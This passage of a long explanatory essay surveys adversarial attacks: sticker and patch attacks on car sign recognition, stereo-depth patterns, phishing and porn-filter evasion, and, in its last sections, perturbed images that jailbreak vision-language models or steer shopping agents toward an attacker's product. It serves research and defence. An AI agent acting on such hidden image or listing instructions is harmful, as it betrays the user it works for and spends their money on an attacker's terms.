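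maximise E[ log P(w | v(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(v(x′), v(x)) ],

where E is the average over views. The first term is high when the model gives the wrong label high probability in most views; it is the average loss for that label with its sign reversed. The second is a penalty for looking different. It measures the distance d between the altered and original object as the camera would see them, in a colour space designed to match human judgement, and λ sets how much this counts.

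At each step, the attacker draws a batch of views, computes how the model's output in each view depends on every point of the surface, and averages the results. Averaging keeps changes that help in most views and cancels those that help in one but hurt in others. The method needs a renderer that can compute which surface points contribute to which pixels. This is simple for a fixed view, because each pixel is a weighted sum of the colors of surface points plus a constant.

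In simulation, 200 altered objects received the attacker's label in 83.4% of views on average. Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed two altered objects in colour, a turtle and a baseball, using designs that also allowed for errors in the printed colours. They photographed each object 100 times from many sides. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 and as a baseball in 10. The researchers had picked both wrong labels at random.

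This answered the objection about angles better than the one about distance. The simulated camera could see an object from any side, but its distance varied by only 20%, whereas a car may detect a sign from tens of metres away and then drive right up to it. The attack also required full knowledge of the model, which was a classifier, not a detector. By December, three of the four researchers who had argued that there was no need to worry had fooled two detectors. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), reports that some of their physical objects also worked, although the attack needed large perturbations.

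### Why the changes usually show

Athalye and colleagues found that fooling a classifier across a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the picture or object. One reason, as in the blurred cat example, is that distance blurs fine patterns, and a coarse pattern has fewer independent parts, so each part has to change more. Some of their altered pictures and objects looked the same as the originals, but others were noticeably different.

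Small changes can survive if the view hardly varies. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the printing experiment of Kurakin and colleagues with budgets of 2/255 to 16/255, but computed the loss from the model's outputs after the physical distortions. In many cases accuracy on the photographs fell to zero. Ordinary versions of the same attacks failed, mostly because printing destroyed the pattern. The set-up is closer to a document scanner than to a camera on a moving car, where the view keeps changing.

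On the street, an attacker can often make a visible change as long as nobody thinks it odd. In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Reiter printed spectacle frames that made a face-recognition system take the wearer for somebody else. They searched for a single colouring of the frames, within the printer's range, that lowered the average loss for the wrong person across a set of head-on portraits of the attacker taken from a short distance. They could change only the pixels on the frames, but by any amount, whereas Kurakin and colleagues could make slight changes across the whole image.

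In 2017 Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues did something similar for road signs, averaging over real photographs of a sign instead of simulated views. Their best-known example is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers, which a classifier labeled as a speed limit sign. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports high success rates in drive-by tests. The stickers are easy to see, but a driver would probably take them for vandalism and stop anyway.

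### Tests on production cars

These experiments used models that the researchers had trained or downloaded. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first success against a commercial system, with altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a car in normal driving. In the same year Tencent's Keen Security Lab stuck three small patches on a road surface, and a Tesla's steering assistant followed them towards the oncoming lane. In 2020 the security company McAfee used a strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera of an older Tesla read the sign as 85, and the car's cruise control began to accelerate. A person would have seen the tape easily and still read 35.

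A successful attack on one car is weak evidence that the attack will work on another, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from model years 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. By agreement with the makers, they don't name the four cars, but they say that all were among these five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

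Wang and colleagues tried to hide signs from the cars with printed patches. They chose the three published attacks that had already hidden physical signs from models other than the ones used to compute the attacks. These were the 2018 version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers for detectors, a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each patch on two public detectors, hoping it would also work on the cars.

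The researchers tested every combination of five car-and-sign pairings, three attacks and two substitute models, 30 in all. For each combination, they drove the car past the sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. All four cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. In 28 of the 30 combinations, they also recognised the altered signs every time. In the other two, the attack worked in all three runs. Both of these involved stop signs and the same car, one with the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues and the other with Zhao's attack.

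Overall, the attacks succeeded 6.67% of the time, compared with an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models in the original papers. Jia and colleagues had reported fooling a commercial car, but their attack failed against all four cars. The stickers that hid a stop sign from one car in all three runs, however, had worked only 18.9% of the time against unfamiliar academic models. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the software to find out why the car was so much easier to fool.

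They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate counts all sales of the five brands, including the one they did not test, and assumes that each brand uses similar software in all its models. A more cautious reading is that one of the four cars tested had a serious weakness, and nobody could have predicted which one.

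### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues noticed that the cars kept signs in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute, and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign in every run. Their software had stored the sign and its location until the car passed that spot.

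An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to keep it hidden for the whole approach, since the car can register it in a second or less, but an attacker who wants to fake a sign has to fool the car only once. Suppose a patch never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half. Most papers report success averaged over frames, which would give this patch a success rate of 50%. But it would never succeed in hiding a sign, because the car would already have registered the sign in the far half, and it would always succeed in faking one.

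The researchers turned this into a measure of success for the whole approach. Let d be the distance at which the system normally first detects a sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest time in which the system can memorise one. The approach then contains m = d/(vt) chances to do so. The experimenter divides the distance into n stretches and measures fᵢ, the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack works. The success rates are

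hiding = ∏ fᵢ^(m/n)  and  faking = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n),

where ∏ is the product over all n stretches. With an attack that works in half the frames everywhere and five chances to memorise the sign, hiding succeeds 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% of the time, and faking 97%.

The formula gives much lower success rates for the published hiding attacks when it is applied to frames recorded outdoors with common detectors. The frame averages below cover distances up to 30 metres, and the figures for the whole approach assume speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

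| Hiding attack on a stop sign | Frames, model it was computed on | Whole approach, same model | Frames, six other models | Whole approach, six other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack by Zhao and colleagues that fakes a stop sign has a success rate of 87.6% over a car's whole approach against the model they used, and 64.2% against other models. It had looked weaker than their hiding attack when measured by the usual average over frames. Faking a sign is so much easier than hiding one that refinements hardly matter. One design raised the average over frames by 22 percentage points but raised success over the whole approach only from 98.2% to 100%.

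The formula multiplies the probabilities of success in each stretch, which is valid only if the stretches are independent. If a given patch on a given day tends to work for the whole approach or not at all, an attack that hides a sign in half the frames could hide it in half the approaches, far more than 3%. The runs with real cars roughly fit this pattern, since the attack always succeeded in either all three runs or none.

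Memory also cannot explain all the attacks' failures. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop signs, while two attacks defeated a car that had it. A faster car also has far fewer chances to detect a sign, since it covers 50 metres in less than four seconds at 30 mph, compared with 22 seconds at 5 mph. The parking-roof test therefore made hiding the sign hard, and 6.67% may understate how often such an attack would succeed on an ordinary road.

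Memory makes these systems easier to defend against attacks that hide a sign, because the defence only has to work for one second of the approach, but harder to defend against faked signs, because the defence then has to work throughout the approach.

### Posters and stripes

A team that shares two members with Wang's took up the easier task of designing posters that a car recognizes as a traffic sign but a person does not. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design the posters, which can resemble street art or advertisements. Some include a panda. The attack has no original picture and no perturbation budget, and everyone on the road can see the poster.

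The patterns, printed at 60 by 60 centimetres, fooled a detector in 83.3% of frames across different distances, angles and lighting conditions. The fake speed limit worked almost equally well by day and night, but the fake stop sign's success rate fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% after dark. Two production cars displayed a speed limit of 5 km/h or a warning about children crossing in 97% of runs. The memory argument predicts this difference from the 6.67% reported by Wang and colleagues, although the cars, signs and attacks also differed.

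The team asked 121 people about the patterns. Only 21% thought that a pattern contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. But only 41% thought such an image likely to appear in daily life. Ma and colleagues call this stealthy, and it is better than the 12% to 18% for earlier patterns that people don't mistake for signs, but most people still found the image out of place. The posters made a simulated car stop in all ten runs. In the real cars, the observers recorded only what appeared on the display, not the effect on driving.

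Signs are not the only thing a car's cameras have to judge. A stereo camera estimates distance from two pictures taken side by side. An object appears farther to the left in the right-hand picture, and the size of this shift, in pixels, gives the distance:

distance = focal length × gap between cameras / shift.

If two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 0.3 metres apart, a fence 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between their pictures. If the fence has stripes that repeat every 20 pixels, each stripe in one picture also matches the neighbouring stripes in the other. Shifts of 50 and 10 pixels therefore fit as well as the correct shift of 30, but they would put the fence 6 metres and 30 metres away.

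Sara Rampazzi's group at the University of Florida and colleagues at two Japanese universities showed that an attacker can mislead a car's system by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of the vehicle ahead. The system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking, according to the university's September news release, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The weakness appeared in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The release gives no success rates. The team will present the study in November.

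The release also says that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that simple repetition inside a small patch had almost no effect (a patch at 7 metres was measured at 7.1) and that the pattern needed more structure. Elaborate structure at the level of single pixels did not help, however, in the tests in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025). When a vehicle drove towards two patches side by side, the one made of bold repeated blocks misled the system, while the one computed pixel by pixel had almost no effect. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) reports that a complete driving system missed obstacles after an entire object was covered with a computed texture.

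These patterns don't have to be faint. Rampazzi points out that ordinary stripes on a fence can cause the same error, which makes it a safety problem even if nobody exploits it. Her group's defence detects when a repeated pattern allows several matches and keeps the system from choosing a wrong one.

An attacker who can reach the camera can tamper with its lens instead of putting something on the road. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratch on one of the two lenses of a commercial stereo camera made it measure a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away.

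### Bags, masks and photographs

Researchers staged all of these attacks, using their own equipment, borrowed or rented cars, and closed sites. To explain why the subject matters, Wang and colleagues list missed signs, sudden braking and speeding as possible hazards, not as events that have happened.

A bag over a stop sign hides it from every make of car throughout the approach, so it would score 100% on the measure on which most stickers score below 15%. Stickers would suit an attacker who wants only automated cars to miss the sign, since knocking it over would affect human drivers too. But the attacker would have to know which cars the stickers work on, and an attentive driver would still see the sign and brake.

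An attacker doesn't need an image generator to fake a speed-limit sign, since a printed copy of a genuine one should fool any car that can read such signs. But people would recognise the copy too, and the authorities would have a clear reason to remove it. Ma and colleagues argue that a poster resembling an advertisement attracts less suspicion and breaks no traffic rule. This is a real advantage if the fake has to stay up for weeks, but a small one if the attacker only wants a single car to brake once.

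An attacker's choice of method against face recognition depends on whether he wants to go unrecognised or be taken for someone else. A mask or a scarf is enough to keep a camera from recognising him, so patterned spectacles are worth the trouble only where a covered face would attract attention. If he wants to pass as a particular employee and nobody is watching the door, he can try holding up a photograph of that employee, which Kurakin and colleagues mention works on some face-recognition systems. For impersonation, the spectacles are useful mainly where a guard would stop a man holding a photograph.

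## Spam, phishing, malware and banned images: what attackers do to filters

Filters for spam, phishing, malware and banned images face real attackers who try every day to get past them to make money, whereas researchers staged the attacks on road signs and cameras. The pages, programs and pictures these attackers send are evidence of which methods they choose.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined some of it from inside the industry in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). Four of the six worked at Meta, Norton or the security company Robust Intelligence.

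### Four layers at Facebook

Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture with a link on Facebook. Researchers usually give him a single classifier to beat, which examines the picture and returns a verdict he can see. Facebook actually has four layers of defence:

1. Automation: is a script or bot taking the action?
2. Access: is the account fake or stolen?
3. Activity: does the account behave like a spammer's, for example in how fast it acts and whom it contacts?
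4. Application: does the post contain nudity, hate speech or other banned content?

The deep networks that researchers tend to attack are used mostly in the fourth layer. A flawless perturbation gets the spammer past a classifier there, but it doesn't hide his bot or his stolen account from the other layers. The layers also share information. If an account looks slightly suspicious, Facebook may allow it fewer actions without blocking it. When a layer finds something malicious, a separate step decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA or wait.

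This account comes from the company and includes no figures for how much each layer stops. But Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), who had full access to deployed systems at Microsoft, reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. Evtimov, the lead researcher, had helped to design the stop-sign stickers. The team concluded that small pixel changes were not a significant concern for such systems, and that much simpler attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models.

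### Attacking a filter that gives no answer

An attacker who can't see a model's parameters can still estimate its gradient if the model gives him a score. He raises one pixel value by a small amount h and notes the score, then lowers it by h and notes the score again. In symbols,

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ stands for a change to the i-th value alone. A picture with 3,072 values takes 6,144 queries for one gradient, and an attack with ten steps takes 61,440. Better methods need only a few hundred queries, but each query still has to bring back an answer.

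A spammer on Facebook gets hardly any feedback from the filter. If his post disappears, he doesn't know which layer caught it, so he may keep adjusting the picture when the problem is his account. Identical posts can also get different responses, and that variation hides the tiny effect of changing one pixel. The automation layer also looks for rapid, repeated attempts. If Facebook blocked each account after 20 test posts, he would need more than 300 accounts to estimate a single gradient.

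An attacker can avoid querying the filter by computing the perturbation on a substitute model and hoping that it transfers to the real filter. But he then has only one try. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component of the system. They recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs, though this can't protect a filter that runs on the attacker's own computer, such as an ad-blocker.

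### A hundred phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website so that visitors will type in their passwords. One security company's detector takes a screenshot of each page and uses several image classifiers to identify logos, compare the page with genuine ones and find login forms. A phisher who wanted to know whether the detector had flagged his page would have to subscribe to the security company's product, visit the page, and wait to see whether it ended up on the blocklist.

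In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages. It gave an uncertain score to 9,174 of those that imitated the 40 most popular targets, and these went to human analysts. Two members of Apruzzese's team looked through them for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100, after viewing 4,600. The other pages they viewed had confused the detector for other reasons, such as a new logo or a changing background. Many of the 100 used more than one trick.

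| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlaid or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

A person who knew the genuine page could see any of these changes, but the victim doesn't have that page open for comparison. For decades, phishers have blurred and cropped text to defeat text-recognition software, and they don't need to know anything about the detector to do so.

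The sample shows that low-effort, visible tricks are common and that they confuse a commercial detector, but it can't rule out that phishers also use imperceptible perturbations. The researchers chose the pages by eye, so they would have missed any perturbation too small to see. They also looked only at pages with uncertain scores. A fully successful perturbation would make the detector confidently score a page as harmless, so the page would never reach an analyst.

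### A contest to fool seven detectors

In 2021 several technology companies held a contest in which the changes did have to be invisible. Each contestant received the code of ten phishing pages and had to get every page past seven detectors without altering how it looked in a browser. An evasion counted if the detector's reported probability of phishing fell below 0.1. Four teams achieved all 70 evasions within the contest's six weeks.

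The organisers ranked these teams by how many queries they had made: 320, 343, 608 and 9,982. The winners, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to build copies of the detectors, which takes many queries. When they saw that the leader had needed only a few hundred, they switched to making elaborate changes to the pages' code, relying on their knowledge of how web pages work. They finished on day 42. The third-placed team, a single person, had finished by day 12.

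Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of an attack's cost. The winners used about half as many queries as the third team but spent up to 84 person-days, compared with the third team's 12, although some of that time went on waiting to see what their rivals would do. A criminal who pays for labour and gets queries free would prefer the third team's method, or the fourth's, which was probably automated.

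The contestants' changes were invisible to anyone looking at the page, but no norm limited how much of the code they could rewrite. Work on images tends to link invisibility to a limit on the size of the change. The contestants had one advantage over real phishers, because they could see the exact score from every detector.

### Programs that still have to run

Malware authors face a different constraint, because their altered file has to work. Changing a pixel value from 116 to 117 leaves a picture looking the same. But on an ordinary PC processor, an instruction byte of 116 makes a program jump to another place if two values are equal, and 117 makes it jump if they are not, so changing that byte by one reverses the program's decision. Yet the author can usually add a million unused bytes to the end of the file without affecting how the program runs. A perturbation budget would forbid this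 padding, even though it would allow the one-byte change that breaks the program.

Gradients are also hard to use here. A detector may work from a summary of the file, such as a list of the system functions it calls, and the gradient may then point towards adding half a function call or removing one that the malware needs. The attacker has to find a real edit that moves the summary the right way and keeps the program working, often without knowing what the summary contains. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a talk about real systems, Carlini says that malware authors have almost no query access to the detector, don't know its features or model, and have no reason to care about norm limits.

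In a 2022 online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, explained why perturbations were not his main worry. He wrote that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with nothing in common for a defender to recognise, rather than computing a perturbation. He also asked why his company should prioritise perturbations when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection.

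### Altered pictures in real advertising

Image filters are closer to the systems studied in most perturbation research, and people do attack them with altered pictures. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied pornographic pictures that advertise sex apps, gambling sites and drugs on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that ban such pictures. Advertisers can alter a picture however they like, as long as it still attracts customers and the contact details stay readable.

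The researchers collected about 4 million pictures between March and August 2018. Their software kept those with text or a QR code, found the people in them, and examined each person separately, so that noise elsewhere in the picture mattered less. It then ran four widely available detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept explicit pictures that at least one had missed. This left 4,353. (In a test on 500 hand-labelled pictures, 91% of those it flagged were correct.)

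Advertisers had added noise to 48.9% of the pictures, covered part of 34.8%, rotated 24.9% and blurred 19.0%, often combining these methods. More than a third of the pictures got past all four detectors. The individual detectors caught between 28.5% and 39.7%, but these figures understate how well they worked, because the software had already discarded every picture that all four caught.

Random noise is a very inefficient way to fool a classifier, but an advertiser who doesn't mind visible changes can add a lot of it. Yuan and colleagues tested noise on ordinary pornographic pictures, and even their weakest setting was effective. It had a variance of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical change of about 73 brightness steps, which is nine times the usual limit of 8. Rotating a picture by 45 degrees helped to hide it, but rotating it by 90 or 180 degrees hardly did. An advertiser could discover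 all this with a photo editor. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) also found that plain noise worked against the pornography detectors of Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Yuan and colleagues also searched their collection for pictures with almost imperceptible changes that escaped all four detectors, and found none. To check that their software could have caught such pictures, they made 200 with a standard gradient-based attack on Yahoo's detector, which passed them all as harmless. Their own software recognised 196 as explicit.

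This is the most direct evidence about what paid attackers choose. Yahoo had published its detector in 2017, so anyone could have computed gradients on it. But the search was stricter than the check suggests, because it would not have counted a picture perturbed only against Yahoo's detector if Google's had caught it. The platforms may also have used other filters, which advertisers could not download.

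By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 accounts that had posted these pictures on Tieba, however well the pictures evaded detectors. These removals support Facebook's layered approach.

### Ad-blockers and lists of banned images

Tramèr and colleagues attacked visual ad-blockers with small changes, most of which they computed with gradients. Carlini judges that this work fully meets his three tests: new ideas, a real system and a realistic attacker. The attacks took place in a laboratory, however, and websites were using other methods in practice. Besides scrambling the code around their advertisements, about 30% of the 10,000 most popular sites planted fake advertisements as bait. If the bait disappeared, the site could detect the ad-blocker and ask the visitor to turn it off.

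Tramèr and colleagues also demonstrated an attack on other users. Someone posts a slightly altered picture on Facebook, and an ad-blocker that examines the whole page mistakes the harmless post next to it for an advertisement and hides it. A subtle change helps because readers will not suspect a picture that looks ordinary. But the attacker chooses the picture, so it does not have to stay close to any particular original.

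One of the ad-blockers used perceptual hashing, which search engines use to find copies of a picture and websites use to recognise known images of child abuse. The technique reduces a picture to a short string of bits that should stay nearly the same when the picture is changed slightly. In the simplest version, software shrinks the picture to a small grid and writes 1 for each cell brighter than the picture's average and 0 for every other cell. Two pictures match if their strings differ in only a few places.

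An image hash that sets each bit by comparing a cell's brightness with the image's average resists small perturbations by design. If no pixel changes by more than ε, neither the cell's brightness nor the average can change by more than ε. A bit can therefore flip only if its cell was within 2ε of the average, which at ε = 8/255 is about 6% of the brightness range. No attack within that budget can change the other bits, whether or not it uses gradients.

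But moving the picture relative to the grid changes which pixels fall into each cell. Tramèr and colleagues added up to three empty rows or columns to the small logo that marks online advertisements, and the hash never matched. A reader would not notice the added space, though the pixel-by-pixel difference could be large. The researchers needed no gradient to find the change.

People who send a banned picture to willing recipients don't need to hide the alteration. In the largest advertising campaign that Yuan and colleagues found, 1,238 of 1,325 pictures were variants of a single image, made with noise, blur, covered areas, transparency and loss of colour. Such variety is useful against a list of known pictures, and close to what Berlin thought attackers would pay for.

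### What companies report

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, including ten cybersecurity companies. They asked which attack on machine learning would hurt each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, six chose theft of the model, two chose adversarial examples, and none chose physical-world adversarial examples. (The answers for all attacks add up to 29, although each organisation had one choice.) One security analyst said that phishing and ordinary malware were the main threat and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

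These rankings are weak evidence of the actual risk. The interviewers suspected that poisoning ranked first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet users had taught to post abuse. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of the subject, and 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they lacked the tools to secure their models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites another study, of 72 participants, which found that awareness was low because security came second to making the product work.

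In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI about what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both inspect the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could inspect the model.

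The number of queries also matters. The table compares the query limits that respondents reported with the lowest number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries open to an outsider | Respondents | Attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 5% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1% | 0 |
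| Unlimited | 16% | – |
| No answer | 19% | – |

An attack that takes 1,000 queries would fit within the limits of about a quarter of these systems. Grosse and colleagues think the small share of exposed systems may help explain why so few people have reported attacks.

But companies may be more exposed than they realise. Nearly half the respondents had taken a model made by someone else and trained it further. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it to compute perturbations that may also work against the company's version. The survey covered AI systems of every kind, so the shares for spam and malware filters could be quite different.

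Academic researchers have rarely studied such filters. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% tested on images and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Most (80%) used standard benchmark data, and 20% included an experiment on a real machine-learning system. More than a quarter did not mention costs.

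### Missing attacks or missing evidence

In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. Apruzzese and colleagues found two reports when they searched it for "evasion" and six when they searched for "adversarial machine learning". A case gets into such a collection only if someone notices it, works out the cause and makes it public. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect or respond to attacks on machine learning. They also found no shared catalogue of these attacks like the one the American non-profit MITRE keeps for ordinary hacking.

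Even an analyst who has the altered file may be unable to tell whether the attacker used gradients or made lucky guesses. Apruzzese and colleagues say that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. In a poster about their work, they concede that real attackers may compute gradients, but that nobody can yet prove it.

People can still notice the harm when a perturbation is imperceptible. If a banned picture gets through, users can see what it shows and report it, and a phishing victim eventually finds that someone has used his password. Staff then have the picture or page that the filter missed, but they probably have no reason to suspect that someone altered it to get past the filter, because filters miss unaltered pictures too.

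A company could check for adversarial perturbations by slightly blurring or compressing the banned images its filter missed, then running the filter again. This kind of processing undid most of Kurakin and colleagues' multi-step attacks, but it should leave most ordinary mistakes uncorrected. If many verdicts changed, the company would have good reason to investigate. A small number of changes would be less conclusive, because an attacker can design a perturbation to survive compression.

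Yuan and colleagues found none of these attacks in 4,353 pictures. If their search would have detected every one, then with 95% confidence the attacks made up less than about 0.07% of such pictures. If it would have detected only one in ten, the limit rises to 0.7%. Both limits are far below the 48.9% with visible noise. They apply to two Chinese platforms in 2018, and there is no comparable figure for phishing or malware.

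Few cases are known, most likely because attackers rarely need these methods when blurring logos or adding noise already works. Detection is too poor to show how often attackers use them. If filters become better at recognising noisy and cropped pictures, attackers will have more reason to try computed perturbations, which can work against commercial products. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers perturbed explicit pictures so that a model's internal description of them matched that of a doll or a teddy bear. Commercial image generators then usually accepted them for editing.

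## Images that steer AI assistants and agents

A filter only classifies a picture, but an AI agent may act on what the picture shows. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it click, type, run programs or spend money for a user. An attacker could post an altered picture on a page that other people's agents visit. The site's staff might delete the picture if it looked wrong, so the attacker has a reason to hide the alteration. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case of an attacker who needed an invisible change, but agents may have created one since.

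### How a picture becomes part of a prompt

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. In a typical open model that accepts pictures, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts these into the same format as the tokens. The language model then processes them together with the user's written request. Each step responds smoothly to small changes, so an attacker with the model's parameters can calculate how every pixel affects the probability of any chosen answer, as with a classifier.

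An attacker has less control over text than over an image. No token lies halfway between "stop" and "go", so the attacker has to swap whole tokens, and the gradient only roughly indicates which swap will help. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried two text attacks on Vicuna, an open chatbot trained not to produce abuse. Even with 30 tokens to work with, the attacks made it produce a chosen abusive phrase at most 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers built test cases on an older model, GPT-2, for which a brute-force search had already found a text that worked. The better attack solved 11% of these, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so weak attacks were at least part of the explanation.

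The same team succeeded every time when they used images, on all the open models they tried. But they started from random noise and set no tight limit on the change, because they wanted to measure the models' worst behaviour and had no particular attacker in mind.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, compare how many possible inputs text and image attacks can choose from. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token texts has 105 digits. The number of possible 512 by 512 pixel images has about 1.9 million digits. If an attacker keeps every colour value within 8 steps of the original, the number of possible images still has about 970,000 digits.

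Attacks can also use text. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would succeed, and Schaeffer and colleagues describe one from the same year that did. Its text strings were computed on open models but also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

### Who has to hide the change

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A malicious user wants a jailbreak, meaning an answer that the model's maker trained it to refuse. Nobody else looks at the picture he uploads, so it can be pure noise. A malicious third party wants to misuse a model that is working for someone else, and he may have to keep the picture from looking suspicious.

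*FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), a university news release, conflates users getting harmful answers from a model with strangers attacking a company's agent. It opens with a picture of a panda that could act as a "skeleton key" to a company's AI agent. The tests it reports used BLIP-2, an older open model, and nearly doubled the number of harmful answers. In one test, an altered picture of a stoplight led the model to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket. Someone who asks for that advice doesn't need the picture to look innocent, and the result is little evidence of what a stranger could do to a company's agent.

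### Sellers and shopping agents

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) studied attacks by a third party. They wrote 200 tasks for a test environment with a shopping site, classified advertisements and a forum. In each task, a user asks an agent for something ordinary, while an attacker who controls one listing or post wants a different outcome, such as the agent putting his product in the cart or reporting the wrong colour. The attacker can change each colour value in a single picture by up to 16 steps, and the picture takes up less than 5% of the page.

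| Agent | What the attacker altered | Model parameters he needed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V with an open captioner | Picture | The captioner's | 67% |
| GPT-4o with an open captioner | Picture | The captioner's | 31% |
| GPT-4o, describing pictures to itself first | Picture | None of the agent's | 19% |
| GPT-4o, using the page directly | Picture | None of the agent's | 10% |
| GPT-4o | Text in his own listing | None | 40% |

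The 67% in the paper's summary depends on the captioner, a separate model that describes each picture in words for the main one. Anyone could download this captioner and compute a perturbation against it. With GPT-4o as the main model, 92% of the captions contained the attacker's message, so the altered pictures delivered false text to the agent. When the agent had no captioner and the attacker had to rely on transfer, altering the picture worked a quarter as often as typing an instruction into the listing.

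These rates also cover only cases where the agent has already reached the altered picture, because Wu and colleagues started each task there. In a separate simulation, attacks succeeded 13% of the time when a small picture appeared on a large page with a written description, and 55% of the time when a larger picture appeared on a small page without a description. The researchers suggest that phone apps may be more vulnerable for this reason.

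A seller may only want the agent to choose his product over others. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, built a mock shop that displayed five products at a time and altered one product picture by at most 8/255. Agents running on open models picked that product 83.7% of the time on average, compared with about 20% when the picture was unaltered. The seller did not control where the picture appeared on the page or which products surrounded it.

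The attacker needed the model's parameters. On three open models, Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V and Kimi-VL, the attack succeeded between 78% and 99% of the time. A rival attack that used small perturbations without access to the model did not change the product's chance of being chosen, which stayed at 17% to 24%. Writing text on the picture, which also requires no access, brought that chance to between 20% and 55%. The attack with full access also worked on fine-tuned versions of the same models, and many companies build their agents by fine-tuning existing models.

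This seller has a better reason to be subtle than most of the attackers considered in 2018, because shoppers would notice an instruction written across a handbag and the shop could remove the listing. But nobody else has the original photograph to compare it with, so the seller could use odd lighting or a busy background if it worked as well. Seip and Hein expect that people would at worst take the altered picture for a low-quality one.

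### Agents that control a whole computer

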